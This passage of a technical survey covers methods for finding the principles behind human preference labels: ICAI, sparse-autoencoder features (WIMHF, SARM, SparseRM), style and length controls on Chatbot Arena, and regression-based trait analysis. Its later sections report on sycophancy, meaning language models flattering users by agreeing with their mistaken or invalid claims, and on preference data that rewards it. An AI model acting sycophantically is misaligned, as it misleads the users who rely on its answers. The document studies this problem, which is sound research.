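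Keeping the near-copies may occasionally help. On the reversed AlpacaEval labels, it raised accuracy from 66% to 70%. The researchers suggest that repeating an unusual instruction helps a model override its preferences. That is plausible, but the gain is well within the variation between runs. They also write that keeping the copies helped on the cats dataset and hurt on the truthful one, but their table shows the opposite. They still recommend removing near-copies in most cases, because it makes the process cheaper and the constitution easier to read.

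### Narrow rules and vague ones

Clifford and colleagues ran the original procedure on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six sets of models. It often produced narrow rules about surface details, which applied to almost no pairs, or broad rules that were too vague to help much in choosing between responses.

Both results make sense for a proposer that sees one pair at a time. From the South African pair, it could suggest "select the response that names Cyril Ramaphosa", which is accurate for that pair but useless elsewhere. It could also suggest "select the more helpful response", which would fit almost any pair in any dataset. Useful rules are more general than the first and more specific than the second, and a single pair gives the proposer little indication of how far to generalise.

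The filter removes the narrow rules but not the vague ones. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o with no constitution agreed with about 73% of the majority labels. If the same model scored the principle "select the better response", it would presumably do about as well. On 200 pairs, that means roughly 145 correct votes and 55 incorrect ones, for a net score of +90. The principle has no content, yet it would easily beat all three principles in the worked example. Comparing each principle with a default judge would show that this one adds nothing, but the ranking doesn't include that comparison.

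Some rules are vague because they combine two things. "Select the response that is more concise and structured" agreed with 42.9% of the relevant labels on Chatbot Arena, while "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with 57.1%. The two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the scoring model mostly judged length and gave little weight to structure. Numbered lists, a common kind of structure, won 62% of the time on the same data, but someone who read only the first rule's score might conclude that voters disliked structured answers.

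Clifford and colleagues' own refinement, ICAI+, rewrites mediocre principles by showing the proposer pairs where each principle succeeded and pairs where it failed. Other researchers have changed the first step, either by collecting more explanations for each pair or by basing each explanation on more pairs.

### More explanations for each pair

In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue that one pass over a pair misses much of what goes into a complex decision. They have a model adopt several personas, which debate the two responses and give competing reasons for preferring one or the other. They derive principles from these reasons and use the principles in two kinds of executor: a language model, and a decision tree that chooses a response through a series of simple questions.

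The evaluation used MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, two sets of preferences about creative work. Creative work is a sensible test for the method because two readers can easily prefer the same story for different reasons. Averaged across tasks, the method predicted preferences better than other principle-based methods and better than prompting a model to deliberate before choosing. Language models also preferred its constitutions when prompted to compare them with others.

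The improvement in prediction is the stronger of these two results. A language model might choose one constitution over another because it is more detailed or better written, which doesn't make it a more accurate account of the labels. The debate produces more guesses about the annotators' reasons, which helps if the right guess would otherwise have been missing, but it adds no new information about the annotators.

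When annotators have explained their choices, researchers have less need to guess the reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) rephrases people's written reasons as principles and then clusters them. The researchers also ran the original ICAI algorithm on the same data, with 622 clusters to match the number their own method had produced. They assessed the constitutions on qualities such as generality, clarity, coherence and whether an AI could feasibly follow them. A constitution could do well on all of these, which are useful qualities in rules for guiding an AI, and still predict people's choices badly.

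### More pairs for each explanation

Giving the proposer five pairs at once, as in the table above, improved results on two datasets and worsened them on two. Findeis and colleagues grouped the pairs at random. The proposer might identify a preference more easily if all the pairs in a group reflected it.

In his MIT thesis, Kostolansky converted preference pairs into embeddings, clustered them, asked a language model to write a principle for each cluster, and checked the principles on held-out pairs.

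His first test used 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The clusters were coherent, but they grouped conversations by topic rather than by why one response was preferred. In one of his examples, a user asks how to put ransomware on someone's computer. The preferred reply explains what ransomware is and how to protect against it, while the rejected one recommends using remote-access software to take control of the machine. The principle might be "don't help people commit crimes", which would also cover questions about burglary or fraud. But in an embedding, this conversation is probably closer to an innocent question about computer viruses than to one about burglary.

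Kostolansky also tried subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's, which should remove some of the shared topic. It can't remove all the topic information, since the two replies also differ in subject matter, with one about protecting files and the other about remote access. K-means was also unstable with 10 and 20 clusters, and some runs failed because the clusters were too uneven in size.

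For the second test, he made a dataset with known rules by relabelling 10,000 HH-RLHF pairs, half with a rule to choose the less harmful response and half with a rule to choose the more helpful one. The method was meant to separate the two halves and recover both rules, but it didn't fully separate them, and he found that the relabelling had itself introduced noise. The task was also difficult because both rules give the same label whenever the less harmful response is also the more helpful one, so it is impossible to tell from such a pair which rule was used.

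Kostolansky concluded that clustering the pairs first had failed to extract a constitution. Based on their own tests, Findeis and colleagues also doubt that more emphasis on clustering would help. Kostolansky suggested sparse dictionary learning as one alternative, which breaks an embedding into many separate features instead of assigning each pair to a single group. A pair about ransomware could then have one feature for computers and another for refusing to help.

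## Discovering features with sparse autoencoders

Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF, named after the title of their paper, breaks the difference between two embeddings into separate features, roughly as Kostolansky suggested. They use a language model only afterwards, to name the features.

### From a pair of responses to a few features

An OpenAI embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting response B's list from response A's gives $e_\Delta$, which represents how the two responses differ. The individual numbers mean nothing to a reader, so WIMHF trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that approximates every difference as a mixture of a few recurring ones:

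$$\hat{e}_\Delta = b + \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction that the SAE learns once for the whole dataset, and one of them might mean "uses lists". The number $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in this pair, and $b$ is a constant. A single linear layer computes the 32 values of $z$, and the SAE then sets all but about four of them to zero. Training minimizes the squared error between the approximation $\hat{e}_\Delta$ and the real difference, without using the preference labels.

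$z_j$ is positive when response A has more of the feature, negative when response B does, and zero when the feature doesn't distinguish them. Most SAEs don't allow negative values. When Movva and colleagues tried an SAE of this kind, a zero could mean either that neither response had more of the feature or that B did, and the SAE tended to learn the same difference twice, once in each direction.

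SAEs for studying the inside of language models have tens of thousands of features, but two answers to one prompt differ in far fewer ways. Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. Going above 32 did not improve predictions of the labels, and a larger share of the features were near-copies or hard to describe. But the number of useful features grew. On Community Alignment, 72 of 128 features were distinct and well described, compared with 24 of 32. An auditor looking for something rare might therefore use more features despite the duplicates.

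Allowing more than four active features per pair would describe each pair more fully, but in the paper's tests it also made the features more repetitive and harder to interpret. Datasets with very long responses may need more. Four is an average, because the SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch of pairs. A pair of nearly identical answers might have one active feature, while a pair of very different answers might have seven. With 32 features and an average of four active per pair, the average feature is active in one pair out of eight.

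The last setting affects how general the features are. The SAE has to reconstruct the differences twice, once with all 32 features and once with only the first eight, and training minimises the sum of the two errors:

$$L = L_8 + L_{32}$$

The first eight therefore have to capture broad differences, which leaves the other 24 free to capture finer ones.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, WIMHF takes five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values and prompts GPT-5 to identify what distinguishes response A from response B in all of them. The prompt requires a concrete answer, which excludes "is helpful". If the B responses all discuss the environment and the A responses don't, the name should be "does not discuss the environment". WIMHF repeats this with different examples until it has five candidate names.

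To test each candidate name, a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and judges which response fits the name better, scoring +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these scores and the feature's actual values. WIMHF keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, but discards the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant. The significance threshold is the usual 5% divided by the number of features (the Bonferroni correction), which is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

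A name can pass this strict significance test and still miss much of what activates the feature. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average in the paper was 0.33. Even a perfect name would score below 1, because the judge has only three possible answers while the feature's values vary in size. Movva and colleagues call the names a starting point and advise reading examples with a range of feature values. Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 of the names that predicted preferences and found all 47 clear and 41 helpful. This is good evidence that the names are readable, but not that they are accurate.

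The test also depends on GPT-5-mini's judgment. *C²R* (2026) compared the model's predictions of when named features would be active with those of three people, and the model and the people agreed 97.3% of the time. This is encouraging, but the 30 features came from inside a small language model, and the task didn't involve comparing two responses.

### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators prefer

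Nothing so far has used the labels. This is what lets WIMHF separate measurable preferences from expressed ones, a distinction that follows from how a preference dataset comes about:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\;\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\;\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt $p$, two model responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and an annotator's label $y$. The prompts and responses determine which preferences the dataset can measure, and the labels record the preferences annotators express. A developer can therefore run the SAE and name its features before paying for any labels, and collect different responses if an important contrast is missing.

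WIMHF's last step is a logistic regression that estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of winning when the difference in length is held constant. Some features matter very little. In a dataset of Reddit comments that Movva and colleagues also analysed, "gives concrete, actionable advice" is active in 15% of pairs, but its estimated effect on win rate is 0%, so readers apparently didn't base their choices on it.

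### How much the features predict

To see how much information the 32 features keep, Movva and colleagues used all of them together in a model that predicts the labels. They report its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Given a randomly chosen pair that response A won and another that it lost, AUC is the probability that the model gave A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

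AUC measures how well the model ranks the pairs, not the share of labels it reproduces. For example, suppose that a model gives A a probability of winning of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 in three pairs that A won, and 0.6 and 0.2 in two that it lost. The win has the higher probability in five of the six possible matches between a win and a loss, so the AUC is 0.83. But choosing the more probable winner in each pair would reproduce only three of the five labels.

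The table compares the SAE features with a regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference and with a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained from Llama-3.2-3B. The last column shows the SAE's gain over 0.5 divided by the reward model's gain over 0.5.

| Dataset | Named features | Of these, predict labels | AUC, SAE | AUC, embeddings | AUC, reward model | Share of gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
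| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features keep 67% of the reward model's gain, which is a lot given that only about four are active per pair. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which presents an earlier version of the method, likewise found that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict. Community Alignment has many predictive features partly because it is the largest of these datasets, which makes weak effects easier to detect.

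Most of the loss comes from converting the responses to embeddings, before the SAE is applied. The embeddings keep only 77% of the reward model's gain, which accounts for about 23 of the 33 missing percentage points. The other 10 are lost when the SAE reduces the embeddings to 32 features. On HH-RLHF, the embeddings lose about half the gain, possibly because WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompt, and whether a reply is evasive or appropriately cautious depends on the question. Adding terms for the interaction between prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF only from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

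These figures make the method look better than it is, because Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. They did this because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. The question about South Africa's president would presumably have been removed too. Movva and colleagues also don't make clear whether the regression left out the features that failed the naming test. If it included them, the features people can interpret predict preferences somewhat less well than the table suggests.

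### Other ways of finding the features

The classical way to reduce 1,536 numbers to 32 is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Movva and colleagues put principal components through the same naming test, and on average 4.9 out of 32 passed, compared with 19.6 for the SAE.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, ran a broader comparison with AI judges as the annotators. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose the better response in 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Because each judge labelled every pair, they could train one SAE on the three datasets together. Each of the five methods they compared produced 32 features.

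| Method | Features named | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA on the differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE on the differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE, 32 most predictive features kept | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PCA on a trained network | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SAE on a trained network | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The second row is WIMHF's approach. Its AUC is one or two hundredths lower than PCA's, but a language model can name more than four times as many of its features. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. Every pair has some value on every principal component, so five extreme examples of a component may have little else in common. In the SAE, each pair has only four active features, so the common element is easier to spot. For the third row, they trained an SAE with 128 features and picked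 the 32 that best predicted each judge's choices. That raised the AUC to PCA's level, but fewer features passed the naming test.

For the last two rows, they first trained a neural network to predict the judge's choices and then looked for features in its final hidden layer. Wedgwood and colleagues describe the result as a 138% improvement in predictiveness. This is a comparison of gains over guessing, for GPT-5.1 only:

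$$\frac{0.81 - 0.5}{0.63 - 0.5} - 1 \approx 1.38$$

The same calculation gives about 112% for Claude and 100% for Gemini. The AUC itself rose by 29% for GPT-5.1.

Wedgwood and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the judges' choices depend on the embeddings in a strongly nonlinear way. That may be right, but the network had other advantages. Its input included the prompt as well as the responses, and it learned its 32 numbers from the judge's labels, which the first two methods didn't use to find their features. Wedgwood and colleagues also don't say whether they tested the final regression only on pairs left out of the network's training. If they didn't, the network's AUC would be inflated.

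The network's features are understandably hard to name, because the network is trained only to produce one score for how much the judge will like a response. Nothing in that training stops it from mixing tone, relevance and refusals in a single number. The features mostly failed the naming test even though it was easier than Movva and colleagues' in one respect, since it used only pairs in which the feature was strongly active.

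### Looking inside a reward model

WIMHF describes a preference dataset, whereas another group of methods uses SAEs to describe a reward model trained on one. The two descriptions can differ because the model may fail to learn a pattern in the labels or retain tendencies from its earlier training that no annotator expressed.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the SAE into the reward model and called the result SARM. They first trained an SAE on web text, using the numbers in the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They then discarded all the later layers and trained the earlier ones on 80,000 preference pairs, with the SAE's encoder fixed. The reward became a weighted sum of the features:

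$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

The larger version has about 65,000 features, of which 192 are active at a time. GPT-4o named the features based on the texts that activated them. "Harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight and "calculations and programming" has a positive one, as one would hope. Some other names seem more specific than the activating texts justify. A feature named "ethical considerations" also responded to a stock closing line that invites further questions, and one named "derogatory and offensive" responded to advice about living under an alias.

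Unlike a description of a dataset, SARM lets researchers change a feature's weight and measure the effect on rewards. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, and the rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose while other rewards hardly changed. This is causal control of the model's preferences, as they claim, but the formula already guarantees that changing $w_i$ changes the reward wherever $z_i$ is active. The experiment therefore tests whether the feature is active on the right responses. It also can't show what caused the annotators' choices, because it only examines the causes of the model's scores.

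Making the reward model interpretable didn't make it worse. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing its trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features contributed to the score.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, built a lightweight reward model from an unchanged language model and SAEs that other researchers had already trained for it. They counted how often each feature was active on preferred and on rejected responses, and kept the 128 features with the largest difference in each direction. A small network then learned to score responses from their positions along these features' 256 directions. The resulting reward model has less than 1% of the trainable parameters of an ordinary one and about the same accuracy.

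One check compared the chosen directions with 256 random ones on three datasets about safety and truthfulness. The chosen directions gave accuracies of 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6%, while the random ones gave 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Because random directions predict the labels nearly as well, high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features are the ones that matter, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer principles from such a model.

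### SAEs or prompting?

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with the ICAI algorithm, using WIMHF's top ten features and ICAI's top ten principles on each of five datasets. In separate regressions for each method, controlling for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were statistically significant, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. When both methods were included in the same regression, 34 of WIMHF's features and 21 of ICAI's principles were significant. ICAI did better in this combined regression on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety.

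The comparison is somewhat unfair to ICAI because its lists tend to contain near-duplicate principles, which are rarely significant in the same regression. The regression also uses exact feature values for WIMHF but a language model's rougher verdicts for ICAI. Still, ICAI's lists had gaps, such as having no principle on Chatbot Arena about headings and bold text, which voters clearly liked. ICAI also tended to produce general rules about being clear and creative, while WIMHF produced specific ones. Each method found features the other missed, so running both is reasonable.

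WIMHF takes much less compute than ICAI on large datasets. Testing five names for each of 32 features on 300 pairs takes 48,000 judgments, however large the dataset is, and the SAE then needs very little compute to score every pair on every feature. Having a language model vote on 32 principles across 100,000 pairs would take 3.2 million votes. ICAI is better suited to small datasets, because it can suggest principles from the nine labels of a single Chatbot Arena user, while an SAE can't learn recurring differences from nine pairs.

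SAEs and ICAI also differ in coverage. An SAE is trained on all the pairs together, so it can detect a difference that is too subtle to stand out in any one pair. It can also learn rare features. One feature learned from PRISM, about the lack of relevant information on Israel and Palestine, is active in 2% of pairs. But an SAE with 32 features can represent few rare differences, and ICAI is better suited to finding them because it examines each pair separately.

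WIMHF can only find what the embedding represents. To test how much the choice of embedding matters, Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with an open model, ModernBERT, and matched each feature to the most similar one from the first run. They describe the results as very similar, and most of the examples are. But this method gives every feature a match, even when none is close. In one loose match, a feature about withholding instructions for "harmful or rude" actions was paired with one about brief, unspecific answers. The check also could not reveal anything that both embeddings miss, such as whether an answer is correct.

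WIMHF's feature names create another problem that ICAI largely avoids. ICAI's scoring model applies the written principle itself, so its votes reflect the principle's wording, at least as the model understands it. In WIMHF, the regression weight is fitted to the feature's values, and the name is a description added later. If the name describes the feature loosely, a rule based on it may predict the labels worse than the feature did. The remedy is to have a language model apply the name to the pairs directly, as Movva and colleagues did when they compared 12 preferences across five datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each. This requires as many as 600,000 judgments, which eliminates most of the cost savings.

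## Measuring how much each feature counts

Features from either a language model or an SAE can be put in a table with one row per preference pair and one column per feature. Researchers can then fit one regression to all the columns together, or score each column against the labels separately. The two methods can produce quite different estimates of how much the same feature counts.

### Reading a weight

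The regression is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that the difference between the two responses' scores is now a weighted sum of feature differences:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \dots + \beta_k z_k)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ response A has than response B. The feature's weight, $\beta_j$, is fitted to the annotators' choices the way a reward model is.

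Suppose that $z$ is 1 when only A has a numbered list, −1 when only B has one, and 0 otherwise, and that its weight is 0.4. Then, among pairs that match on every other feature in the regression, having the list multiplies a response's odds of winning by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. This would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 60%, but a 90% chance to only about 93%, because the curve flattens near 100%.

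A weight therefore has no single equivalent in win rate, so researchers usually average the change in win rate over the dataset. Movva and colleagues fit a separate regression for each feature, controlling only for the difference in word count. They then compare the average predicted win rate when the feature favours A with the average when it favours B. On HH-RLHF, this difference is 7 percentage points for giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question. The two averages are roughly 53.5% and 46.5%, so a study that measured from 50% would report an effect half as large. They also rescale every feature to have a standard deviation of one, so that weights for features measured in different units, such as words and lists, are comparable.

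### How a length control shrinks a trait

Lists tend to make an answer longer, and annotators may like the length and not care about the lists. Suppose that each of 1,000 pairs has one response with a list and one without:

| The response with the list is... | Pairs | It wins | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| longer | 800 | 520 | 65% |
| shorter | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| either | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

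Taken alone, lists win 60% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of $\ln(600/400) = 0.41$. With length in the regression as well, coded 1 for the longer response and −1 for the shorter one, the weights have to satisfy two equations:

$$\beta_{\text{list}} + \beta_{\text{length}} = \ln(520/280) = 0.62$$

$$\beta_{\text{list}} - \beta_{\text{length}} = \ln(80/120) = -0.41$$

The solution is a weight of 0.11 for lists and 0.51 for length. Between two responses of equal length, the one with the list should win about 53% of the time, although the table contains no such pair and the figure assumes that the two effects add up. The 95% interval for this estimate is 49% to 57%, which is wider than the 57% to 63% interval without the length control. Because the new interval includes 50%, these data no longer show that lists help.

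### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Real votes show much the same pattern. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to Chatbot Arena's ranking formula: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_{m(A)} - \beta_{m(B)} + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same logistic curve as before, $\beta_{m(A)}$ is the strength of the model that wrote response A, and the $\gamma$s are the style weights. Each $z$ is the difference between the two responses' values for a style feature, divided by the sum of those values, so 40 tokens against 20 gives a much larger $z$ than 520 against 500. The researchers then normalised these values to make the weights comparable.

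| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The weight on lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, while the weight on length hardly changes. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage in length would raise the chance of winning to about 56%, and a one-unit advantage in lists would raise it to less than 51%. The adjustment also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

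Having a separate term for each model helps when better models also write longer answers. The model terms account for much of that link, so the weight on length depends more on variation among answers from the same models. But quality also varies between answers from the same model. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Controlling for length then removes some of the effect of quality along with the effect of padding.

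*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to an AI judge. It fits a regression to the judge's choices, then predicts what they would have been if the two responses had been equally long. This raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's results and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking did not yet control for length, so the improvement suggests that the AI judge favored long answers more than Arena's voters did.

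In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the features, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Length still had the largest weight, at 0.238. The weight was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one. Without controls for length and formatting, the weight for a very positive tone was 0.042, so about a third of its apparent effect came from overlap with those features. The weight for emojis was close to zero with or without those controls. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, but the emojis in its answers probably had not won it votes by themselves.

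Other rankings have since adopted such controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for length and formatting, and also for loading time, which an analysis of the text could not have found. In February 2026, Arena (formerly LMArena) released the code behind its leaderboard as a package called Arena-Rank.

### Traits that a language model has to judge

A program can count lists, but judging which of two responses is more truthful requires reading them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested whether preference data reward sycophancy, the tendency to seek users' approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including which response was more truthful, more polite and better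 at matching the user's beliefs. They coded each judgment as +1, −1 or 0.

They fitted a Bayesian version of the regression, which keeps each weight close to zero unless the data support a larger one. It correctly predicted 71.3% of 1,000 held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model on the same dataset. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but five features with effects of that size, all favouring the same response, would give it a 77% chance.

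Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though authoritativeness was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances of being preferred. The finding about matching the user has become a standard reference for the claim that human feedback encourages sycophancy, but the wording of the questions makes it hard to interpret. GPT-4 had to say which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, a response without meat fits that description better, but it isn't sycophantic. Some of the feature's weight presumably reflects ordinary helpfulness.

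In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from such features. They used GPT-3.5 or the smaller Flan-T5-XL to score each response separately on 13 traits, such as readability and factuality. They added length as another feature, then fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two responses' scores. With GPT-3.5 scoring, the largest weights on HH-RLHF were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality.

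The weight on helpfulness explains little, because "helpful" is close to the criterion the annotators had to use. It also affects the other weights, since the weight on factuality reflects only what factuality adds to a general impression of helpfulness. With Flan-T5-XL, the largest weight was 0.420, for a trait named "fail-to-consider-context". The trait's scale probably runs opposite to its name, because the better answers score higher on it in the paper's examples from GPT-3.5. Checking a few examples before interpreting a weight's sign would catch this.

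Having only 14 weights made the model stable. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data, and the compositional pairs gave consistent scores with about 500 examples, while ordinary reward models were much less consistent. They also had each model pick the best of 16 answers. With Claude 2 as the judge, the pick beat a random answer 81% of the time when GPT-3.5 had scored the traits, 74% when Flan-T5-XL had, and 59% when the picking was done by an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5-XL. This is good evidence that the features are useful for choosing answers, at least as judged by another AI, but a model can choose well even if its weights don't match what the annotators valued.

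The researchers had to think of the 13 traits themselves. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) replaced them with automatically discovered features. It reports comparable performance with the same number of features and better performance with more.

### Do four simple signals add ten points?

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report a large gain from giving reward models four extra features of each response. They trained the models on HH-RLHF from ten existing language models, then added the response's length, whether it refuses, a toxicity score, and the similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. The best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84 and its accuracy from 72% to 83%. All ten models gained between 0.07 and 0.10 in AUC.

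| Added to the best model | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.74 |
| Refusal | 0.76 |
| Length | 0.77 |
| Similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 |
| All four | 0.84 |

The features barely differ between preferred and rejected responses, which makes their gains puzzling. Preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, refusal rates are 72–73% in both groups, and the similarity scores are almost identical. Oprea and Bâra reply that features that are weak alone can matter in combination, and their model does include interactions between the text and the features. That is possible, but the table suggests that the features overlap rather than reinforce one another, since their separate gains add up to 0.16 and all four together gain only 0.10. A refusal rate above 70% is also implausible for a dataset in which more than half of the comparisons are about helpfulness,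 which suggests that the refusal detector often flags responses that aren't refusals.

The final accuracy is well above the 52-billion-parameter model's 72% on the helpfulness part and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Go and colleagues say the best starting model, a DeBERTa reward model, had already been fine-tuned on data that included HH-RLHF. If that data included any of the test pairs, both the 0.74 and the 0.84 are inflated, though this wouldn't explain the difference between them. The paper reports no error margins or repeated runs, and it doesn't make clear which two classes the AUC separates. Until someone replicates the result, it is weak evidence that length, refusal, toxicity and similarity carry much information that a reward model can't get from the text.

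### A score for one trait at a time

Feedback Forensics avoids regression altogether. For each trait, an AI model picks the response that shows it more, and Findeis and colleagues compare those picks with the annotators' choices. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of relevant pairs on which the trait's pick and the annotator's choice coincide. The chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.5, because the toolkit shuffles the order of the responses. The trait's strength is then

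$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

where relevance is another name for coverage.

Suppose a trait applies to 400 of 1,000 pairs and agrees with the label in 280 of them. The agreement is 280/400 = 0.7, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Relevance is 400/1,000 = 0.4, so strength is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Subtracting the 120 disagreements from the 280 agreements and dividing by 1,000 gives the same result. Strength is therefore the ICAI filter's net votes as a share of all pairs, and it runs from −1 to 1.

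Strength has the same weakness. A trait that applies to every pair and matches the label 58% of the time has a strength of 0.16, and so does one that applies to 16% of pairs and always matches. Reports of strength should therefore include relevance or kappa. Values on real data are small. On general Arena votes, the highest was 0.17, for structured formatting.

Findeis and colleagues estimate a 95% interval by recomputing the strength on 10,000 random resamples of the pairs. In the worked example, the interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.20. But the interval covers only sampling error. In the earlier example, lists would still have a strength of 0.20 even if length explained all of their success.

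### What distorts the numbers

When two features nearly always occur together, we can't tell from the data how much each one counts. In the list example, we could separate the effects of lists and length mostly because of the 200 pairs in which the shorter response had the list. With only 10 such pairs and the same win rates, the interval for lists at equal length would have run from 37% to 68%. Wide intervals are one sign of this problem, and weights that change a lot when some of the data are left out are another. Sharma and colleagues refitted their regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and the weights stayed fairly stable. But the weights for agreeing with a user's stated beliefs and implied beliefs tended to move in opposite directions, so they reported the combined effect of the two. Merging near-duplicate features like these is usually the best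 remedy.

Errors by the scoring model are harder to notice because the regression still runs on bad labels. If the response with a trait really wins 70% of the time, and the scoring model picks the wrong response at random in 15% of pairs, the measured win rate will be 64%. More data would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 70%, although Sharma and colleagues argue that labelling errors matter little in a large dataset. In a joint regression, errors can also shift weight from one feature to another. For example, a program counts length exactly, while a language model judges informativeness roughly. Because longer responses tend to be more informative, length will take some of the weight that belongs to informativeness. People, or at least a different model, can relabel a few hundred pairs to find such errors. Sharma and colleagues got similar results when Claude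 2 did the labelling, which is reassuring as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

A single weight can also hide opposite preferences on different prompts, as it would for humour in VibeCheck's data. On Chatbot Arena, answers with a very negative tone beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because of prompts like "Roast me". Arena suggests that users who ask for insults prefer the chatbots that supply them. If a feature's weight changes when the analyst splits the data by type of prompt, each type needs its own weight.

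Sycophancy is an example of this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to rate how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They calculated a gap in the same way as strength, taking the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more and subtracting the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 points on HH-RLHF, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 on Community Alignment. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, it rose to 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but fell to 3.4 on HH-RLHF and −2.3 on Community Alignment. On HH-RLHF, the gap was also much smaller when the stakes were high (2.9) than when they were low (12.5). The weight that Sharma and colleagues found therefore probably averages over many prompts on which agreeing was appropriate, although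 the newer study doesn't hold the other traits fixed.

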